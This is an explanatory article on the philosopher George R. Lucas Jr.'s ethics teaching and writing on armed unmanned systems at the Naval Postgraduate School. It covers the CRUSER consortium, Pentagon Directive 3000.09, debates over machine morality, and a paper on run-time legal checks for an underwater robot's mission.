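# George R. Lucas Jr. and the teaching of ethics to engineers of unmanned systems at the Naval Postgraduate School

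## Lucas, the Naval Postgraduate School and its robotics consortium

George R. Lucas Jr. is a philosopher who works on the ethics of war and new military technology. He taught ethics and public policy at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, while the US Navy was expanding its research there on unmanned systems, which are vehicles and weapons with no person aboard, whether steered remotely or run by their own program. Between about 2011 and 2015, he taught and argued about these machines through the school's robotics consortium, wrote a paper with roboticists on building legal limits into an underwater vehicle's orders, and drew up eleven precepts that would make ethics part of an engineer's working duties.

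Lucas came to philosophy from physics. Penn Law's *George R. Lucas, Jr* (2019) lists a physics degree from the College of William and Mary and an award for research in particle physics, published in *The Physical Review* in 1973. Lucas then began graduate work in physics at Northwestern University but switched to philosophy, receiving a doctorate in 1978. Sandstrom's profile of Lucas for the honor society Phi Beta Kappa traces the interest in military ethics to Lucas's student years during the Vietnam War. In it, Lucas argues that a country which entrusts people with deadly force owes them "the most rigorous and demanding educational preparation", in ethics as well as tactics.

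For some years Lucas held two Navy posts at once. Carnegie Council's biography, *George R Lucas*, lists the Distinguished Chair in Ethics at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, and a professorship of ethics and public policy at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. Neither this biography nor Penn Law's gives a starting year for the Monterey job. But the Carnegie text describes *Anthropologists in Arms*, published in 2009, as Lucas's most recent book, so it probably dates from that year or the few years after, and Lucas already held both posts by then. By 2019 Lucas was emeritus at both schools. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's staff page, *George Lucas*, gives the same two emeritus titles, and the Naval Academy's *Stockdale Center Staff* lists Lucas as a former holder of the Annapolis chair. In retirement Lucas also spent a year in an ethics chair at the Naval War College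 in Newport, Rhode Island, and so has taught at all three of the Navy's institutions of higher education.

### A university for serving officers

The Navy runs the Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university whose students are mostly active-duty officers, including some from other services and countries. A list of student theses from 2012 includes a US Army major's work on flight paths for unmanned helicopters, a Tunisian Army major's work on a ground vehicle that navigates and maps with a laser scanner, and two Navy lieutenants' comparison of autonomous airships for hauling supplies. A whole class of systems engineers did its final project on an unmanned combat boat.

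The same students go on to buy and command such machines. Lucas's post was on the public policy side of the school, in what a Naval Postgraduate School newsletter calls the Graduate School of Business and Public Policy, one of four schools on the campus. Courses there and elsewhere covered the cost of future robots and the number of people needed to run them. In the summer of 2012, a class in campaign analysis planned a war at sea in which unmanned underwater vehicles scouted for submarines and carried weapons. Admiral Bradley, who has led Joint Special Operations Command, earned a master's degree in physics at the school and received a provisional patent for the research in 2006.

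At Monterey, the people who specify, pay for and deploy armed robots could all be in one classroom, and some would go on to do each of those jobs in turn. A philosopher at a civilian university might write about such robots for years without meeting anyone who does any of these jobs. Others besides Lucas also taught ethics at Monterey. George Lober taught ethical decision-making and technical writing for 21 years until 2018, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethics Professor George Lober Honored Through Namesake Lecture Series*. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, formerly of the Air Force, joined the defense analysis department.

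### CRUSER

In March 2011 the school set up the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER) at the direction of the Secretary of the Navy. The Secretary had made unmanned systems a priority, and the school was trying to coordinate robotics research that its departments had been doing separately. Jeffrey Kline, a retired Navy captain, directed the consortium, and Timothy Chung, who worked on defenses against drone swarms, ran research and education. The fullest early account is the consortium's annual report for fiscal year 2012, *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* (Englehorn, 2012).

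Its motto began "From Technical to Ethical" and went on "From Concept Generation to Experimentation". CRUSER had four goals:

- to be a source of ideas for using unmanned systems, both in operations and in technical research;
- to run experiments that test those ideas;
- to give the whole Navy a place to learn about unmanned systems;
- to give the whole Department of Defense a forum for shared education, research and experiment.

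The last of these had grown. In a notice of December 2011, sUAS News' *CRUSER*, the forum was still for the Navy alone.

Ethics appears in the consortium's motto but not in its four goals. It was also among the topics that the consortium meant to study, along with legal constraints and the trade-off between a machine's autonomy and the risk of its mission. The advisory board had seats for undersea warfare, intelligence, mine warfare and field experiments, but none for law or philosophy. But in January 2012 CRUSER helped to sponsor a two-day ethics symposium at the Pentagon, and one of the eight research projects it funded that year dealt with ethical constraints in planning a robot's mission, which Lucas later wrote about in a paper with roboticists. The other projects included navigation by camera, reconnaissance of tropical cyclones and an underwater network of sensors.

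Membership rose from 375 to just over 800 during fiscal 2012. These were not staff. Anyone with an interest in unmanned systems could join, and members received a monthly newsletter and invitations to events, so the figure measures the reach of a mailing list more than the size of a research program. The money is a better guide to how serious the Navy was. The consortium expected $200,000 in fiscal 2011, $1.4 million in 2012, $3 million in 2013 and then $5 million a year from 2014 to 2016, or $19.6 million over six years. (That was the plan as of November 2012, and the later sums were still only expectations.)

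Much of the work followed a fixed path from workshop to conference to field trial. At the first workshop, in September 2011, 20 students and 15 engineers formed four teams and proposed more than 40 ideas for unmanned systems. The leadership kept five areas, including defense against drones and ways to disable a target without physical force. Presenters refined the ideas at a conference in May 2012, and three projects went forward to experiments at sea or in the air. Englehorn mentions that, as a side effect, officers left the workshop with a better grasp of the technical view, and engineers with a better grasp of the operational one. This matters for anyone who wants to teach engineers ethics.

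By 2026 CRUSER was an established part of the school. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* describes a community of 3,000, with funding from the Office of Naval Research, a graduate certificate in robotics engineering and a seed grant program. According to the page, the consortium's researchers have submitted 45 patents and delivered 100 drone "solutions" to the fleet. The page still includes a version of the motto, in a sentence on the range of research topics, but the achievements it lists are all technical.

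### The law that a naval robot would have to obey

Most of the argument at Monterey about armed robots depended on a few ideas from the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs how force may be used in war. One example is enough to explain them. Suppose a destroyer captain finds an enemy naval boat laying mines in a shipping channel, with two fishing boats close beside it.

Distinction, which Lucas also calls discrimination, is the rule that civilians and civilian objects may never be targets. The captain may aim at the minelayer but not at the fishing boats.

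Proportionality applies even when the aim is lawful. A heavy missile would sink the minelayer and would probably kill the fishing crews as well. The captain has to judge whether that expected harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, a channel free of mines. Lucas also uses "proportionality" to mean using no more force than the objective needs. If a few rounds from the deck gun would stop the minelayer, the captain should not fire the missile, even if no fishing boats are in sight.

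Rules of engagement are orders that set when and how a military unit may use force. The captain's rules might require a radio warning before firing, or an admiral's permission to fire near a neutral coast. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids.

If an unmanned vessel took the destroyer's place, these demands would be very unequal as engineering problems. A programmer can write "do not fire inside these coordinates" as a simple test. Telling a minelayer from a fishing boat is harder because it depends on sensors and recognition, but engineers can measure the machine's error rate on a test range. Weighing the lives of two crews against an open channel requires a value judgment, and testing cannot establish the right answer.

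### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

While Lucas and the consortium were working on these questions, the Pentagon issued its first policy on them, Directive 3000.09, which then Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed on November 21, 2012. The following week, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human input.

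The directive is sometimes taken for a ban on such weapons. It was a review procedure with a general standard attached. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), designers had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the text never fixed what level was appropriate. Three classes of weapon could go through the ordinary process for buying arms:

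- Semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and lost its communications, it had to be unable to choose and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as a volley of missiles. They could not select people as targets.
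- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

Any other weapon covered by the directive needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. They had to be satisfied with its provisions for human judgment, safeguards against failure, realistic testing and legality. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary could waive all of these requirements except the legal review. The directive did not cover unarmed unmanned vehicles or mines, so it did not apply to a robot that only searched for mines.

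"Semi-autonomous" has a slightly different meaning in the directive than in Lucas's writing. Under the directive, whether a system is semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. Lucas uses the term for a machine that runs alone within a set mission but refers specified decisions, which need not be about targets, to a human.

The directive also required training. The services had to certify that operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limits well enough to exercise judgment over it. These clauses cover operators, commanders and military units but not the engineers who design the weapon, an omission that Lucas's precepts were meant to address.

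The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised on January 25, 2023, kept the structure of the 2012 text and its phrase about human judgment. It exempted more weapons from senior review, so that supervised autonomous systems could now defend unmanned vehicles and vessels as well as crewed ones, and could protect a base from a distance over a network. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the Chairman in the approval process, and substantially modified weapons had to be reviewed again. The revision also added five ethical principles that the department had adopted in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. One official became responsible for developing curricula for the staff who test autonomous weapons. These curricula cover testing rather than ethics, but they are closer to teaching engineers than anything in the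 2012 text. Breaking Defense reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but had imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive came under pressure again on June 5, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The 90 days ran out on September 3, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 one.

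Analysts also disagreed about what the new text should cover. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, favored a more modest update. In Congress, a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

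It is hard to judge from outside how well the directive has worked, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons went through its review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that weapons and other Pentagon projects that use AI do not always closely follow the department's wider AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The projects it surveyed included systems for recognizing targets. That same month, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December 2 an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

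## Seminars and a newsletter debate on whether machines can be moral

CRUSER taught ethics mostly through occasional events. Lucas had organized a similar event in Monterey, a three-day workshop called "Ethics and Warfighting Technologies", in August, probably of 2011. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, it brought engineers and scientists together with ethicists. Lucas had co-founded and co-directed the host, a separate consortium on emerging military technology based at Arizona State University. Jeffrey Kline, CRUSER's director, told the participants that faculty with ethics expertise advised students and colleagues who worked on unmanned systems. Lucas wanted the discussion to go beyond prohibitions, to "what we should do, and must do" to keep the country secure with the least loss of life.

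### The robo-ethics events

CRUSER's own series began on January 25 and 26, 2012, with the Pentagon symposium "Robo-Ethics: Rhetoric or Reality". As sUAS News had announced, it consisted of four independent two-hour panels and was open only to Defense Department employees. More than 100 people came. The first panel asked whether robots were a revolution in warfare or just its next step, and the second dealt with the law of armed conflict. The third, on reciprocity of risk, asked how facing technology it cannot match affects the weaker side's moral choices, and whether both sides will still keep to the rules of fighting. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Panel Four* (2012), the fourth started from the point that nobody blames a radar operator when the radar breaks, unless the operator was negligent. It then asked who should answer for a robot, since responsibility becomes more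 ambiguous as autonomy increases.

Englehorn describes the intended audience in one place as operators, acquisition professionals and engineers, and in another as war fighters and policy makers. The program's subtitle was "A Symposium for the Warfighter". So engineers were welcome, but nothing suggests the organizers built the two days around engineering work. The participants were mainly concerned with practical questions about what the discussion would mean for policy on fully autonomous systems, how far money was driving decisions, and how to fit such weapons among the options a commander is willing to use. In a survey afterward, most respondents found the event worthwhile. Several wanted the next one to include contractors and outside academics in the audience and to use fewer naval examples.

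The organizers planned a repeat in San Diego for May 2013, though it is unclear whether it took place. The series continued in Monterey on September 24, 2013, with a public debate on whether autonomous weapons promise more ethical danger or more ethical reward. Students attended as part of a workshop on innovation in warfare. Joshua Foust, a journalist, argued for the weapons, and Heather Roff, a political theorist then at the University of Denver, argued against them. Bradley Strawser moderated. In the Naval Postgraduate School's account, Foust's main point was that people are "deeply flawed moral actors in war" and that a machine has no urge to avenge a dead friend. Roff replied that a machine has no mercy either. On liability, she asked whether a robot that killed the wrong person would be guilty of "algorithmic manslaughter". Foust answered that no commander would want a weapon that performed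 worse than a soldier, and Roff cited the early M16 rifle as a flawed weapon that a government had rushed into battle.

In 2014 the format was a panel on a future crisis in the South China Sea. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Robo Ethics 2014* (2014), the panelists were to give guidance on dilemmas in the scenario. They included a lawyer, an ethicist, and people from robotics, industry and military operations.

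The April 2015 session linked students and faculty in Monterey and at the Naval Academy with junior officers from the Navy's Third Fleet. Ray Buettner, who had succeeded Kline as director, led it by video link. According to the Naval Postgraduate School (2015), Buettner asked whether machines should ever be allowed to make the decision to kill, and what "decide" would even mean in that case. The group also discussed where the human should stand in relation to selecting and engaging a target, and who should answer for a wrong one. Buettner saw no need for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, on the grounds that existing law already provided adequate safeguards. (United Nations delegates were debating one in Geneva at the time.)

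In the exercise that went with this session, three teams of junior officers, one in Monterey and two in San Diego, described the battlefield they expected, setting aside constraints from policy, law and ethics. Englehorn's report for 2015 calls this "taking the lawyers and ethicists out of the mix", an odd design for an ethics series. The exercise was meant to inform later discussions of law and ethics by first establishing what officers wanted robots to do. That is a reasonable way to find the hard questions, but it also teaches officers to think of law as something that comes after the concept, whereas Lucas wanted engineers to treat legal limits as part of the specification.

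### What Lucas taught, as far as the records show

It is hard to establish which of these events Lucas taught at. The 2012 annual report does not name the symposium's panelists, but it lists their professions, including applied ethics, and notes that they came from all three of the Navy's educational institutions. Lucas held posts at two of the three and may well have been on a panel. The school's accounts of the 2013 debate and the 2015 session do not mention him, and its notice of the 2014 panel does not name the ethicist.

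The records also don't show whether Lucas taught a course for engineering students. CRUSER's 2015 report lists 21 courses and class projects connected to unmanned systems, on subjects such as control systems, marine navigation and search theory, but none is an ethics course or is by Lucas. The list is a selection, so it does not rule out a course elsewhere in the school's catalog, particularly in public policy, where Lucas worked. The 2012 report gives a sample of the talks that CRUSER supported on campus, on subjects from underwater gliders to guided parachutes, and none has ethics in its title. In May 2012, CRUSER hosted the first meeting of an effort to align robotics courses at Monterey, Annapolis and Newport, but Englehorn does not mention ethics in describing it.

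CRUSER occasionally funded work in philosophy, and not all of its invited speakers supported military robots. It helped fund a conference on just war theory that Strawser's committee planned for October 2015, with 37 papers chosen from more than 90 submissions. A Monash University ethicist who was a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) gave a CRUSER Colloquium talk for the Naval Postgraduate School.

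### The exchange with Captain Goffi

The best evidence of what Lucas contributed to CRUSER's discussions is a single page in its April 2012 newsletter, which contains a short article by Captain Emmanuel Goffi, who lectured on ethics at the French Air Force Academy, and a response by Lucas (CRUSER, 2012). The two hardly disagreed. Lucas used Goffi's distinction to argue against both the enthusiasts for "ethical" robots and the people who wanted to restrict armed ones.

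Goffi complained that people use "autonomy" in two senses without noticing. Technical autonomy is a machine's ability to act without immediate or ongoing human control, and it comes in degrees. Moral autonomy is the capacity to judge right and wrong and to act on that judgment. For the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whom Goffi quotes, it belongs to a will that gives itself its own law. A robot's program comes from someone else, so even a robot that runs alone for months is not autonomous in Kant's sense. Goffi adds that moral behavior involves more than applying the right rules. It also involves learning what is good and bad and acting with intentions, which machines do not have. Increasing a robot's technical autonomy therefore does not make it morally autonomous, and Goffi sees no reason to demand that it be.

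Lucas set this against a dispute between two computer scientists. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech expected that armed autonomous robots would eventually obey the law of armed conflict at least as well as human soldiers, and perhaps behave more humanely. He had presented a design for an "ethical governor" at Monterey in August 2011. This component blocks an unlawful use of force after the robot's controller proposes it and before the robot carries it out. His wider design, according to an abstract quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, also includes ethical constraints built in from the start, a way of advising operators of their responsibility, and "affective functions", roughly an artificial counterpart of emotion, which would adjust the robot's behavior after it acted unethically.

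Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, a co-founder of ICRAC, drew the opposite conclusion. In Lucas's summary, Sharkey warned that more and more complex software for autonomy would be unstable and unpredictable, with probably disastrous results for the people operating it. ICRAC therefore wanted international regulation. (Arkin and Sharkey were still arguing in May 2014, when they debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations, as Robohub noted.)

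Lucas replied that both had made the problem harder than it was. A cruise missile and his own Roomba vacuum cleaner are technically autonomous, since they get past obstacles and finish their tasks with little human oversight. But the missile does not change its mission on the way or object to its target, the Roomba does not consider whether to shoot an intruder, and nobody needs them to. Lucas wanted military robots to be "finite state" machines of the same kind, with a fixed set of states, set rules for moving between them, and a tightly scripted mission. He argued that engineers should make them safe, reliable and compliant with the law, and stop talking about machine ethics, because legal compliance was "a far simpler domain of behavior to engineer".

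Lucas's quarrel with Arkin is partly about words. Arkin's design enforces the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are exactly what Lucas wanted a robot to obey. If the governor were not called "ethical", Lucas would have little in it to object to. Arkin's use of artificial emotions is a real difference, because Lucas thought a machine could comply with the law without them.

Lucas is less fair to the critics. The reply groups their worries with the Terminator and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and describes both extremes as preposterous. Yet it also dismisses as needless the worry that nobody would be meaningfully accountable for a robot's war crimes, though CRUSER's own symposium had given a whole panel to accountability less than three months earlier. The moral objection does not depend on a thinking machine either. Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of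 Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website, proposed "machines shall not decide to kill" as the kernel of a treaty. Lucas could correctly answer that a missile decides nothing in the moral sense. But if a simple program picks out a person and fires, it kills someone no human chose, and Gubrud's objection stands whether or not we call this a decision.

### Can a machine obey the law without judgment?

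Lucas's advice depends on machines being able to comply with the law without making moral judgments. They clearly can with a rule such as a no-fire zone, but proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, which no sensor can do. In the 2013 debate, Roff made the related point that a lawful robot would need all the "context dependent and nuanced facets" of the law turned into ones and zeroes.

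The best defense of Lucas is that the robot doesn't have to do the weighing. In the case of the enemy boat laying mines near two fishing boats, an officer can decide before launch that sinking the minelayer is worth a certain risk to the fishing crews, and can order the robot to hold fire if any other vessel comes within, say, 500 meters. The robot then only has to measure a distance. If something happens that the order doesn't cover, it requests instructions or leaves.

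This works, but it shifts the moral judgment to whoever sets the distance. Choosing 500 meters instead of 200 means deciding how much danger to strangers is acceptable, and an engineer may have made that choice. The rule also works only while the officer's assumptions hold. If the minelayer is about to close the channel to a hospital ship, stopping it matters more, and a fixed distance doesn't account for that. A cautious rule can keep the robot lawful by making it hold fire too often. The Navy might accept that for an underwater scout, but it would be harder to accept in a city, where civilians are nearly always within range. And once the robot has to weigh the lives itself, it is no longer comparable to the cruise missile or the Roomba, because people settled all the questions of value for those machines in advance.

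Lucas's argument seems right for scripted missions in sparsely populated places and unproven elsewhere. He wrote that robots should comply with the law "just as human combatants do", but human combatants comply with proportionality by using their judgment.

### Lucas's forecast of Pentagon policy

In his reply to Goffi, Lucas also predicted that the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, then in its final drafts, would allow lethal force only on semi-autonomous platforms, with a set mission script and human oversight. He expected that fully autonomous systems would carry non-lethal weapons at most, protect themselves mainly by evasion, and not be approved to identify targets independently.

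Lucas was about half right. The November 2012 directive did favor semi-autonomous weapons and non-lethal autonomous ones. But it also let supervised autonomous systems defend ships and bases, and senior officials could approve others, including lethal ones, after extra review. On ICRAC's site (2013), Gubrud quoted the directive as covering "force by autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems", under the headline "US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead". The headline overstates how permissive the policy was, since the extra review was a real hurdle.

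Paul Bello of the Office of Naval Research took a view closer to Lucas's. In the slides for his talk *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he wrote that there was no foreseeable plan to take humans out of the loop for lethal force. This described the Pentagon's intentions, but the directive permitted more.

### The Santa Clara talk

On September 30, 2013, six days after the Monterey debate, Lucas took the argument to a general audience in a free public talk at Santa Clara University, where he had once taught philosophy. The Commonwealth Club's *Robot Morality* (2013) had advertised the talk with the question "Can we out-source morality to a robot?" According to Green, in *Robot Morality*, Lucas's answer to whether a machine can have a conscience was "no", and his answer to whether engineers can design a robot that complies with the laws of war and the demands of morality was "maybe". Viodi's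 *Robot Morality* (2013) gives a more confident account, in which Lucas believes such a robot is possible.

Lucas said that philosophers like borderline cases, but engineers start with easy problems and only later move to hard ones. Autonomous robots could not handle ground fighting in Afghanistan, so the military would not use them for it. Reconnaissance and guarding zones where people are generally not allowed were better places to start. The main example was a robotic submarine that meets warships. Lucas pointed out that a human commander in that position would often have to ask for permission to use force, so a robot would too. A robot can also hold its fire when attacked, since nobody aboard will die.

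Lucas thought that robots might one day reach the level of a newly recruited Army private, the least experienced person whom the military expects to follow the rules of engagement. Reaching that level may be the hardest part of the program. One of Lucas's examples was a robot that detects AK-47 rifles in enemy territory. Detecting a rifle is a recognition problem, but a private also has to work out whether the man holding it is a fighter or, as in Lucas's example from the newsletter, a local shepherd.

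On one point, Lucas went further in the talk than in the newsletter. In 2012 he had called it a mistake to describe robots as potentially "more ethical" than soldiers. At Santa Clara, according to Green's summary, he conceded that robots with good enough rules "might actually be more moral at war than humans", because they are never angry or racist, and said that if this ever happened we should use them. The wording may be Green's, but the view is close to Arkin's. Lucas balanced it with a warning, close to Sharkey's position, that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable. Green also reports that Lucas told the audience that under Pentagon guidelines a robot could be "either autonomous or lethal, but not both". That matches the April 2012 forecast better than the directive, which had been in force for ten months.

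Lucas still advised engineers to leave artificial conscience aside for now and "build something we know how to build". Viodi quotes him as saying "Machines don't care," and in his view they do not need to care to comply with basic law and morality. In an essay the same year, Lucas (2013) asked why anyone would hold a "science-fiction debate" about machine morality when reliable, safe and lawful machines were much more feasible.

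The Navy later funded the more ambitious idea anyway. In May 2014, the Office of Naval Research, which had co-sponsored the Pentagon symposium, offered university researchers $7.5 million to develop robots capable of moral reasoning, according to *US Navy wants smart robots with morals, ethics* (Payne, 2014). The office envisioned using them in search and rescue, first response and medicine.

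## Building legal limits into an underwater robot's orders

In *Automated warfare*, Lucas imagines an unmanned underwater vehicle on a surveillance mission near islands that China and Japan both claim. It finds a rival country's submarine surveying the seabed for minerals. The submarine tries to escape into a marine sanctuary that a third country administers and neither vessel may enter. A human captain in pursuit would have standing orders to contact headquarters for clearance or break off the chase. Lucas argues that engineers can "relatively easily" program the robot to do the same.

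The sanctuary is a convenient example because its edge is a line on a chart, and the robot only has to determine which side it is on. The engineering behind Lucas's claim is in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), a conference paper he wrote with three roboticists at Monterey, Donald Brutzman, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee. The paper proposes testing each task of a robot's mission against legal and ethical limits, both before and during the task.

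Most of the engineering came before Lucas's involvement. Brutzman, McGhee and Davis published an ethics-checking program and the test runs that the 2013 paper reprints in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (2012). The 2013 paper does not credit its sections to individual authors, but Lucas probably wrote the passages on the law of armed conflict and on the dispute over machine morality, which closely resemble his own articles.

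### Why the authors started under water

There are few civilians under water. According to Brutzman and colleagues, charts usually show what has been built on the seabed, and trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. The remaining concerns are the occasional whale, a sanctuary, a drift net or perhaps a crewed deep-sea dive. The principles of distinction and proportionality are therefore much easier to apply there than on land or in the air.

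Lucas also gives a practical reason. During the Cold War, rival submarines shadowed each other at great risk and expense, and no navy can routinely afford that now. One crewed vessel could instead command several robots. Each robot would have about as much freedom as the captain of a crewed submarine on the same job, since both follow the same script: search, find, report, then continue or return.

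The paper also stresses that the vehicle is only semi-autonomous, because when a maneuver might cross a legal limit, it either goes home or refers the decision to a human commander. The paper is too quick to say that this complies with the Pentagon's 2012 directive, since an armed robot that asked a commander about sanctuaries but chose its own targets would not count as semi-autonomous under it.

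### A ship's crew in software

The robot's control software copies the chain of command on a submarine. It has three layers, an arrangement that dates from 1993 and that its designers call the Rational Behavior Model:

- The Execution Level does the work of the enlisted crew. It moves the rudders and diving planes and sets the engine speed, reacting in real time.
- The Tactical Level does the work of the officers on watch. It combines those movements into behaviors such as following a route or searching an area. It also maintains the robot's picture of its surroundings, so a breach of a legal limit shows up here first.
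- The Strategic Level takes the place of the commanding officer and chooses the next goal. It handles no numbers and receives no data on position or speed. All it gets is a report on whether the last goal succeeded or failed.

The top layer is a finite state machine, the kind Lucas had recommended in the CRUSER newsletter. Each state is a goal, such as searching an area, and whether the robot achieves it determines the next goal. The same series of successes and failures therefore always produces the same series of goals.

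Brutzman and colleagues call this machine, together with the robot or person that carries out its commands and answers its queries, a mission execution automaton. They present it as a generalization of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine is a finite state machine attached to an endless tape. In a mission execution automaton, a robot with sensors or a person at a keyboard can take the place of the tape. A person can therefore play the part of the robot and rehearse the whole mission before any robot goes to sea.

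The planner can add a legal limit without changing the rest of the software by attaching a yes-or-no question to a task, for example whether the robot is outside a hazardous area. The answer can come from a human supervisor, a simulation or the robot's own sensors. If a task has several questions, the answers combine into a single yes or no. If the result is no, the task counts as failed, and the mission moves on to whatever goal the planner has listed for failure.

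In Lucas's scenario, the robot's task would be to follow the submarine. It would check whether it was still outside the sanctuary and end the pursuit if it was not. The other option, asking headquarters, is less developed. The paper lists twelve top-level tasks, from Attack and Jam to Patrol and Search, and none is a request for permission. The paper leaves cataloging the situations in which a robot must report to a human and get permission to future work.

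### Counting the ways a mission can go

The worked example is a peaceful mission to search two areas, take a sample of the water or seabed and meet another robot. It is written in XML, a text format that both people and software can read, and each goal specifies what comes next. The first four columns below restate that listing. The last two count the possible sequences of outcomes from each goal onward. These counts are not in the paper but were calculated from the listing.

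| Goal | Task | After success | After failure | Sequences with two outcomes per task | Sequences with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 18 | 87 |
| 2 | Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Return | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | Meet the second robot in Area C | Return | Return | 4 | 9 |
| Return | Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted | 2 | 3 |

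The sequences are easiest to count from the bottom. The return trip can end in two ways. The meeting leads to the return trip whether it succeeds or fails, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 sequences from the meeting onward. The search of Area B likewise leads to the meeting either way, which gives 2 × 4 = 8. Sampling leads to the search of Area B if it succeeds (8 sequences) and to the return trip if it fails (2), which gives 10. The first search leads to either sampling (10) or the search of Area B (8), for a total of 18.

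The argument for accountability depends on a person being able to work through all 18. Once the tests are complete, a senior mission specialist can approve the orders and answer for any errors in them. In the 2012 version, that specialist could be solely accountable for the orders, and one named person at each lower level would answer for the code.

Rehearsal can also expose orders that are clear but foolish. When Brutzman and colleagues went through this mission in 2012, they wondered why the robot should go home after failing to get a sample in Area A, when it could try Area B. They also wondered why the robot should carry on after getting a sample, if the sample was the point of the mission. They concluded that only a higher authority could say whether the orders were wrong. The 2013 paper uses the same orders.

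The 2013 paper also suggests a separate exit for ethical failure. With only two exits, a log cannot show whether the robot stopped because it couldn't do the task or because it wasn't allowed to. If the third exit always leads to the same place as ordinary failure, the count rises to 87. The running totals are 3 for the return trip, then 9, 27, 33 (27 + 3 + 3) and 87 (33 + 27 + 27).

That is still manageable by hand, but the number of sequences grows quickly. A chain of ten goals, each leading to the next whatever its outcome, has 1,024 sequences with two outcomes per goal and 59,049 with three. The paper promises exhaustive testing only for missions "of reasonable complexity" that contain no loops, since a loop could repeat forever.

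### A test run that broke its own rule

In the printed tests of the ethics checks, the mission has two added rules. If the robot cannot search Area A ethically, it must go to Goal 4, the meeting with the second robot. If it cannot carry out Goal 3, Goal 4 or the return trip ethically, it must abort the mission.

In the first run, the program prints the order "Search Area A!" and then the question "Ethical execution possible?" The tester types no. The program reports that it has aborted this phase because the command was unethical, and prints its next order, "Search Area B!" The same question follows, the tester types no again, and the program aborts the whole mission.

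The second order is wrong because, under the first rule, the robot should have gone to the meeting in Area C. The 2013 paper prints the rule and the run together without mentioning that they conflict.

The 2012 paper has the same mismatch. In it, Brutzman and colleagues report that they examined all 19 possible sequences of answers and agreed that the program applied the rules correctly. But the code they printed sends the robot to the meeting and has only 18 possible sequences. (The match with the 18 above is a coincidence.) Sending the robot to Area B instead gives 19, so the mismatch probably arose because they tested one version of the program and printed another.

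Nothing was at stake in this run, and the error would be easy to fix. But exhaustive testing should catch this kind of error, and three experts who had looked at every sequence did not report it. A specialist who approved these orders based on the tests would have been accountable for a robot that went to the wrong place.

The evidence in the 2013 paper comes from computer simulation and from walk-throughs like this one, in which a person types the robot's answers and so tests only the logic of the mission. The simulation ran the search-and-sample mission in AUV Workbench, a program in which the lower layers of software steer a virtual vehicle through a physically realistic sea. The printed tests of the ethics checks are all walk-throughs. The paper lists further simulation of missions with ethical limits as future work, to complement sea trials and, where possible, come before them.

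### Which parts of the law fit a yes-or-no check

Brutzman and colleagues write that every check "must have a determinable answer". Earlier in the paper, they describe the concerns behind proportionality as "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable". Together, these statements mean that a robot of this design cannot check proportionality directly.

The paper gives several answers. One is that the problem seldom comes up under water, which is reasonable for a mission like the sanctuary chase. Another is that robots apply force so precisely that their use "largely guarantees" better compliance with proportionality than any conventional alternative. This answer is much weaker, because precision reduces the harm to bystanders but someone still has to judge whether the remaining harm is excessive.

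Their best answer is to refer the decision to a human. The robot then checks whether the commander has authorized the attack, instead of whether the expected harm is excessive, which has no determinable answer. A yes-or-no check would also work for a distance that an officer sets before launch, as in the minelayer example.

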